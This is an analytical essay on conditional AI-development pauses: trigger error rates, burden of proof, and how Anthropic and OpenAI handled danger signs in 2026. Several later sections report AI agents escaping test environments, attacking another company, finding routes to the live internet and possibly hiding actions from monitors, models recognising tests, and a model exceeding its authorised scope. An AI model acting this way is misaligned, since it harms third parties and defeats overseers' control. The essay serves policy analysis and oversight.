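Treaties and company policies seldom state error rates. They use phrases such as "shown to be dangerous", "cannot be ruled out" or "shown to be safe", each of which implies a different cut-off. Suppose all three apply to the same bell-curve test. "Shown to be dangerous" might mean a score that only one harmless model in 1,000 would reach. "Cannot be ruled out" might mean a score above the level that 98% of dangerous models exceed. If a model must be "shown to be safe", development might stop unless its score is so low that only one dangerous model in 1,000 would score below it.

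| Development stops if the model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Acceleration-favouring side's credence after an alarm | Caution-favouring side's credence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has been shown to be dangerous | 43% | 0.1% | 90% | 46% |
| scores above the running example's cut-off | 90% | 5% | 27% | 14% |
| might be dangerous, and nobody can rule it out | 98% | 19% | 9% | 4% |
| has not been shown to be safe | 99.9% | 57% | 3% | 0.3% |

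With a 20% action threshold, the acceleration-favouring side accepts only "shown to be dangerous" among the three phrases, while the caution-favouring side accepts only the other two. The cut-offs that suit both sides lie between these phrases, and everyday language has no fixed phrase for them. A clause that both could sign might stop development at a score that one harmless model in 20 would reach, as in the running example. Negotiators may therefore miss a possible agreement if they argue over wording instead of rates like this one.

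A better test can also make a phrase acceptable to the side that favours acceleration. If dangerous models scored on average four standard deviations above harmless ones, instead of 2.9, the same reading of "cannot be ruled out" would produce false alarms for only 2.6% of harmless models. After an alarm, that side would consider the model 44% likely to be dangerous, which would be enough for it.

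When no useful test exists, the burden of proof determines whether development pauses. Development never pauses under a rule that requires proof of danger, and always pauses under one that requires proof of safety. Pausing when danger "cannot be ruled out" then has the same effect as pausing when a system is "not shown to be safe", since both rules require evidence of safety before development can continue. This is why the two sides disagree most about the burden of proof where the science is weakest.

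The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, openly reverses the burden of proof. Its signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably, and strong public support. In the terms used here, the proposed ban has a release condition but no trigger.

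If such a ban covered the next step in AI, the acceleration-favouring side would regard it as pausing now, with an expected loss of 0.98 in the running example, compared with 0.057 under the trigger. But the ban covers only superintelligence, so someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible or centuries away would give up little by signing, just as confident skeptics give up little by signing a conditional pause. Somebody would eventually have to decide which systems were close enough to superintelligence for the ban to apply, and that would reopen the argument about triggers. No test result or other evidence about a model's safety can satisfy the condition of public support, because that condition addresses Häggström's question of who may take the gamble.

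Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something between the two in November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits could move as safeguards improved. Developers would bear the burden of proof only at agreed points and could work freely until they reached one.

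### When a demand for evidence is a way to delay

People who want strong proof before any restriction have a serious case. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that if policymakers choose "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems before they regulate in new ways. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that nobody has past data to check estimates of the risk from AGI against. A halt to development is about as committal as a policy can be, and in the running example a false alarm stops harmless developers for a whole pause and makes everyone who would have benefited from their work wait.

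Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Harms to society are harder to study than a model's answers to test questions, so researchers study them less. A good record can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 after nine successful missions. A shuttle with a one-in-20 chance of failing on each launch has a 63% chance of completing nine without failure, so nine successes are weak evidence that the tenth launch is safe.

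Casper and colleagues also note that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, in language that closely resembles some recent statements about AI. They add that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. This is a good reason to scrutinise the argument, but it does not refute it. Karnofsky, who wants tripwires, also has financial ties to the industry, though he discloses them.

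The most useful contribution from Casper and colleagues is to distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and they accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, such as by requiring them to register models, assess risks, admit independent assessors and report incidents. Poor understanding is a reason to adopt these rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. They also defend using compute thresholds to trigger them, since a false alarm would only make a company do unnecessary paperwork.

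A pause is substantive regulation, so their argument does not justify an immediate one. It does justify the testing and reporting needed to estimate a trigger's hit rate. Bommasani and his co-authors also favour registration, evaluation and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gives regulators no particular role in these. The two groups therefore disagree less about collecting evidence than about whether governments should compel companies to provide it.

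Proposing a conditional pause partly tests whether people who demand evidence before acting are sincere. They should be able to name evidence that would be enough, and should usually be willing to commit to acting on it. Refusing every trigger suggests that someone is stalling, but does not prove it, because they may honestly think that every proposed test would raise too many false alarms.

### Who judges, and how much margin to leave

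A company that writes its own trigger, runs the test and interprets the result can interfere at every stage, and it can also revise the rule. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said the changes would tighten the framework, which dates largely from 2023 and may well need them. But signatories of a pause agreement could not rely on a trigger that one party could rewrite when its own models were about to meet it.

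Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears much of the harm. But companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers and society's weak points. Some shared arrangement seems necessary, in which outside examiners test the models, governments contribute what they know about threats, and neither companies nor governments can change the cut-off alone. Karnofsky also expects if-then commitments to succeed in the long run only with qualified external auditors and regulatory backing.

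The judge also needs a fixed baseline. If a company may count only the risk its model adds to that of its competitors' models, each company can excuse a dangerous model by pointing to the others. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could then act recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

Even an honest judge can be surprised, so the pause should be triggered some distance before the danger. Karnofsky calls this distance a buffer. Koessler and colleagues say it should be larger when the harm is greater and harder to reverse. The Dutch nuclear industry applies a similar rule. An accident that kills ten people may have a probability of at most one in 100,000 a year. Compared with that limit, an accident that kills 100 people must be 100 times less likely, and one that kills 1,000 must be 10,000 times less likely. The expected number of deaths must therefore fall as accidents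 get larger.

With AI, it is hard to know where the danger begins. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki's post puts GPT-4 at about 0.91 on OpenAI's logarithmic scale for perplexity. A later model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. A limit at 0.72 would leave a margin if he is right. But he is extrapolating from a few models, and the figures come from OpenAI's own code, so outsiders can't easily check them. The less anyone knows about where the danger starts, the wider the margin has to be, and a wider margin means the trigger will stop more models that are harmless.

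### Responses short of a full stop

A graded response makes false alarms less disruptive. Many industries use two limits. Above the higher one, a risk is unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce. Between the two, operators must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", the point at which further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit might mean notifying the board or a regulator, or running further tests with outside examiners.

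OpenAI's rules of August 2026 combine a low standard of proof with a limited response. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes monitors that look for unauthorised access and other dangerous behaviour. When they flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the affected activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on showing safety, but an unnecessary pause interrupts only one activity, so even people who favour speed might accept the rule.

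In the running example, suppose that a partial response loses a tenth as much as a full pause when there is no danger, and prevents half of the harm when there is. Its action threshold is 0.1 / (0.1 + 2), or about 5%. The acceleration-favouring side, which puts the probability of danger at 9% after a "cannot be ruled out" alarm, would refuse a full pause but accept the partial response. The two sides could then agree on an early, limited response that the all-or-nothing rule would not allow.

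The partial response also weakens the case for a full stop, which is now worthwhile only above a credence of about 31%, because the extra half of the harm it averts has to justify the other nine-tenths of the cost. The side that favours acceleration is only 27% sure of danger after the running trigger fires, so it would now choose the partial response. To get its consent to a full stop, negotiators would have to raise the cut-off until the false-alarm rate was just below 4%. People who favour caution should therefore ask how much harm a partial measure prevents. If it averted only a tenth, it would avert no more harm for its cost than a full pause.

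### How a pause ends

The side that favours acceleration has most to fear from a pause that never ends, because its opponents need much more evidence before they will resume. In the running example, the opponents wanted three clean test results after an alarm, while the side favouring acceleration wanted one. If nobody writes the release condition in advance, each side will propose its own after the alarm, when the developers are already losing money.

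Karnofsky's rule lets work resume once the safeguards are good enough that users can't extract the knowledge of how to make the weapon and thieves can't steal the weights, even though the model still contains that knowledge. In August 2026, OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese described a similar condition for the company's training runs. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that work would stay stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the new security requirements. Such a condition sets no end date, but engineers know roughly what they must build, so developers can shorten the pause by working harder.

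Other conditions require a scientific advance. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that his proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Nobody can say when, or whether, researchers will make such an advance. A developer could accept a halt until its security improves and still reasonably refuse one that lasts until somebody solves an open problem.

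An expiry date would remove that fear, but it would shift the burden of proof to those who want the pause to continue. If a pause ends after a year unless a panel of judges renews it, a slow or divided panel could allow the release of a model that may still be dangerous. The same panel could hold back a safe model indefinitely if the pause lasts until the judges lift it. The agreement could instead set a date for the release test, put the pass mark in writing, and have a second panel ready to run the test if the first does not act. Developers would know when their model would be tested, and a dangerous model could not be released simply because the panel was slow.

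## What companies did when danger signs appeared

An agreement on triggers, judges and release tests works only if the side the evidence goes against still honours it after an alarm. In the running example, if people who favour acceleration decide after an alarm that the false-alarm rate was 8% rather than 5%, their credence falls from 27% to 19%. That is just below their threshold for pausing, so they can go ahead in good conscience. Nobody is likely to know a real trigger's error rates well enough to prove them wrong.

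They can also cite rivals as a reason not to pause alone. The 20% threshold assumes that a needed pause averts four times as much harm as an unnecessary one causes, which is plausible only if everyone pauses. A company that pauses alone averts less harm, because a competitor may build the same dangerous system. At a credence of 27% that a pause is needed, pausing alone is worthwhile only if it averts at least 68% of the harm that a joint pause would. A company with that credence that expects its rivals to cause half the harm anyway can therefore sincerely favour a joint pause and refuse to pause by itself. The caution-favouring side, at 96%, would pause alone even if this averted only about 1% of the harm.

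The side more worried about risk can also back out of the agreement when the trigger isn't met. It can decide afterwards that the trigger misses more dangers than it had thought, or claim that signs weaker than the agreed one already justify stopping.

### Triggers that people might have written in 2020

In 2025, some advocates of a pause asked which if-then commitments people would have written in 2020, and proposed that AI companies behave as if they had signed them. They thought a sensible commitment from 2020 would have called for a pause if AI showed what looked like deception or misalignment, or pretended to share its makers' goals. By 2025 models had done all of this or come close. The advocates concluded that companies should stop, at least until AI safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place.

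This is partly true. Behaviour that would have alarmed people in 2020 had become familiar by 2025, which doesn't show that it was safe. But a trigger persuades an opponent mainly because both sides named it before they knew the result. Someone who chooses a 2020 trigger in 2025 already knows which signs have appeared and can leave out the ones that haven't. The triggers people wrote down in 2023 were stricter. The anonymous essay in favour of conditional pauses named an AI's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, and the forecasters who debated AI risk that year settled on a similar question.

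Apparent deception may also be weak evidence of danger, since models learn from human writing, which is full of deceit. Suppose that 95% of dangerous systems would show it at some point, but so would 60% of harmless ones. Seeing it would raise the estimated probability that a system is dangerous from 2% to about 3% for the side favouring acceleration, and from 60% to about 70% for the side favouring caution. Only people who already wanted to stop would have reason to. Those who argue that danger signs have already appeared also count one case in which a model scored below the threshold, because the result was close enough to be ambiguous. A skeptical signatory would fear that a pause could be triggered in the same way.

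Skeptics can also apply a rule retroactively. In 2023 some people would have considered anything more powerful than GPT-4 too dangerous to build. Companies have since put much stronger models into wide use without a catastrophe, so under such a rule those people should have lowered their estimates of the risk. But neither side's retroactive rule binds people who did not agree to it. The proposed release condition has a similar problem, because it makes AI safety researchers the judges, and the skeptics in the 2023 forecasting study said those researchers' opinions would not change their own.

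Companies did write some commitments down in advance, and their record is better evidence.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards that a model must have once it reaches a given level of capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording was a little softer. PC Gamer quotes the policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outstrips the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic would judge both how capable its models were and whether its safeguards were adequate.

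After 29 months, Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge for cases in which Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an unsigned and critical account, quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports another reason, Anthropic's admission that the capability thresholds used as triggers had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

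Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. In place of the old pledge, its table of contents lists a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's page on the policy's history shows three more versions by the end of May.

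Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider companies' safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is sound but incomplete. Someone at 27% refuses to pause alone for the same reason. But the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company. It could also have kept the pledge with the exception for rivals that METR described that year, which requires a company to admit the danger openly before it continues. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can continue without breaking any promise. It did announce the change publicly,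 and the reasons it gave did not concern any particular model.

The ambiguity of the thresholds is more troubling for conditional pauses in general. If the company that wrote the thresholds and ran the tests could not easily tell when a model had crossed them, two opposing sides will find it even harder. Removing competition would not solve this problem, because competition does not cause it.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

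OpenAI also wrote its condition for pausing before it had a model that could meet it. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. The High level requires safeguards before release, and the Critical level also requires them during development. Under the Critical rule for cybersecurity, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

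The halt therefore ends when OpenAI has written a standard. The framework was fairly specific about what triggers the halt, but it left the content of that standard open. A separate clause requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues, but it gives no figure for what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, likewise found it very unclear what degree of assurance would be enough at the High level. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process, so everyone involved in the decision works for or oversees the company.

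On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, while other work on the model continued. It also extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test it.

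On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold. It was the first model the company had placed at that level. The new controls were in place by then, and four days earlier OpenAI had restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the safeguards were sufficient for release, which began on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

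The framework calls for extreme caution and extra safeguards when the company forecasts Critical capability, and OpenAI provided both. It does not state that "cannot rule out" is enough for a halt. One reading is that the company acted early, on weak evidence, with a limited response, which even people who favour speed might accept. A less generous reading is that Astra was probably at or near the Critical level throughout August while development continued in part, and that OpenAI declared the trigger met only when it could also declare the release condition met, so the halt clause was never in force. Evaluations of this kind take weeks, so the announcements do not settle which reading is right.

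In the framework, OpenAI also said that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. The announcement of 1 September still used the 2025 definitions and did not mention a new version, so the rule for the most dangerous category of model was unfinished when the first such model arrived.

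The evidence for the safeguards came largely from OpenAI's own tests. In one set of attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past this layer, though other layers stand behind it. In tests designed to tempt a model into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task, the older model tried in 56% of cases and Astra never did. This is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way outside tests, but it may not, because models are increasingly able to recognise tests. Nobody had said beforehand what refusal rate would count as a pass, so outsiders could not check the verdict even if they accepted every figure.

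Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the release's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, and might slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI evidently accepted that its customers would face some false alarms. It also estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity it monitors, which is a continuing expense rather than a single delay.

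The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also disclose the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its announcements about Astra. Anthropic's exception depends instead on how large a lead Anthropic has.

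### Pauses that no rule required

Most of the best-known pauses of 2026 followed incidents that no company had named in advance as triggers for a pause. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributes the pause OpenAI announced in August to this kind of escape, and OpenAI's own account of 1 September describes a two-week pause after the incident.

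| When, in 2026 | What stopped | What prompted it | What the company had written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI's research work with certain tools, and two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Agents attacked another company during a test | No specific trigger or response |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Possible Critical capability | The threshold, but not the safeguards |
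| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The incident and early results from Astra | The threshold, but not this response |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | No specific trigger or response |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | No public trigger |
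| Announced 30 November | General release of new advanced Anthropic models, and the start of its next training run | Precaution | No specific trigger |

A general commitment to safeguards may still have made these decisions easier, since OpenAI already had teams and procedures for dangerous capabilities. But the framework did not list agents escaping from a test as a reason to stop training. It focused on what a model could do, and put a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards in a lesser category, for further research. In July, the company was frightened by how its models behaved, including models it had not placed at the Critical level.

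OpenAI's September pause shows how a company resumes training when it has set no release condition. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. They succeeded by several routes, some of which led to the live internet. The company repaired the faults, tightened its networks and restarted training on 1 October. It reported finding no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open the possibility of routes that take more effort.

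The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, also found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. If a trigger depends on monitoring, a fault like that lowers its hit rate without anyone noticing, and people are then more reassured by the absence of warnings than they should be.

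These pauses were also short. On the person-affecting arithmetic used earlier, even if an 11-day stop at one company delayed the benefits of AI for everyone by 11 days, the delay would lose only about 0.02% of what is at stake. The stop would be worth it if it cut the chance of everyone dying by one in 4,400. Nearly anyone on either side could accept such a pause, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a company would accept one that lasted years or handed its lead to a competitor.

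OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the costliest decision in the table for a single product. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during internal tests. Less than four weeks earlier, the company had praised Astra for staying within its scope and called it its most aligned model to date. OpenAI deserves some credit for reversing itself on such evidence. But its decision concerned the release, and a model that exceeds its authorised scope can also do damage inside the company.

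Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February but slowed down in November anyway. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved the early training of its next model from November to January, giving it six extra weeks to improve security and move staff to safety work. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for research on their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security or safety problem had prompted the delay, which he called costly. The company had gone public 11 days before. Evidently a company can pause without a pledge, at least briefly. It would also be hard to argue that a pledge would have produced a longer pause, because Anthropic had reported no breach of its safeguards that the old rule would have covered.

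### Whether the events changed anyone's mind

An open letter published in the summer, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for government support for an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter asked for preparation for a slowdown, so signing it was a smaller commitment than agreeing to a conditional pause. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people then became far more alarmed when they learned details of the July incident, partly because OpenAI had supervised its agents less closely than they had assumed.

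Amodei publicly changed his position in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and that two developments in the previous months had convinced him. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these were the growing use of AI to build its own successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents. He warned that within six to 12 months misaligned agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, the amount OpenAI's framework uses to define severe harm. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

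His three-step plan did not call for a halt. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic adopted the first step at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could only hold back what they released. If he is right, companies will at most keep a rule about release, which would not protect anyone from a model that causes harm before release, as the models in July did.

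Others did not support a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to his own company's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. President Trump also rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes his reason as "whoever wins AI wins" and reports that China dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook". Within weeks, Trump had nonetheless agreed with leading companies on a voluntary accord to police themselves and had set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. Those steps required little of him and were consistent with his objection to a slowdown.

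The pattern fits the idea that the same evidence can multiply everyone's odds of a disaster and still leave their estimates far apart. Amodei had written about the risks of AI for a decade, so the July incident added to worries he already had. Zuckerberg's and Trump's refusals don't show that they learned nothing from the same incident, since somebody whose credence rose from 2% to 10% would still be below a 20% threshold for pausing. Endorsements don't prove a change of belief either. Alberto mentions the suspicion that Amodei's essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market debut, though a company that wanted only publicity would be unlikely to delay its next model after the shares had been sold.

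Amodei still rejected a pause in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not.

That last remark describes a kind of conditional pause, but its trigger is a change in the beliefs of the company's leaders rather than anything observable. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would find out that it couldn't. The objection is strong, because what is known about disputed evidence suggests that a company's leaders will be slow to reach a conclusion that would close down their business.

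### What binding rules would add

A law could remove the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge, because competitors under the same law would have to stop too. The law need not be worldwide. In the running example, the side that favours acceleration finds a joint pause worthwhile if it averts at least 68% of the harm that a worldwide pause would. A purely American law would therefore satisfy that side if foreign developers would cause less than about a third of the harm during the pause. Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the frontier and China is too far behind to matter much. People who think China is close behind will put its share of the harm higher and want an international agreement first.

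AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, originally proposed an international effort before serious domestic regulation. It now suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better. That order lets a government require its own companies to submit to testing, and learn how well the tests work, before it has to persuade another state to rely on them.

Legal requirements could also let outsiders act as judges. Companies currently admit embedded evaluators voluntarily, and Mowshowitz reports that they haven't given them the full access of an employee because they have intellectual property to protect. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, independent testing and audits. Mowshowitz supports these requirements but doubts they will be effective, since a company could comply with a law by producing a risk report that reveals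 little.

Existing laws give some support to this worry. GovAI notes that companies' voluntary policies served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices align with the California and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go further than the law. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic also wrote one framework for California's law and another for itself. A company that promises the state less than it promises the public can withdraw the extra promises whenever it likes, as Anthropic did in February.

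Amodei's list also includes "speed limits" to stop AI from entirely taking over the building of its successors, and a broader effort to pace development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development. Unlike a conditional pause, such limits apply whether or not a danger sign has appeared, so the side that favours acceleration would bear the delay even if it is right about the danger. In the running example, a trigger was worth about 8 days of harmless delay to that side, less than the 14 days for which Anthropic now holds new models back from research. The comparison is rough, since other work continues during the wait, but it suggests that skeptics may be less willing to accept a speed limit than a trigger they expect never to fire.

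An international rule would also test how far rivalry explains the refusals. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If so, his objection is mainly about China, and a treaty that China signed and other states could verify would answer it. Mowshowitz expects him to say no, because two of Amodei's three reasons for opposing a pause, the benefits of AI and his confidence that people can build it safely, would remain even if everyone stopped.
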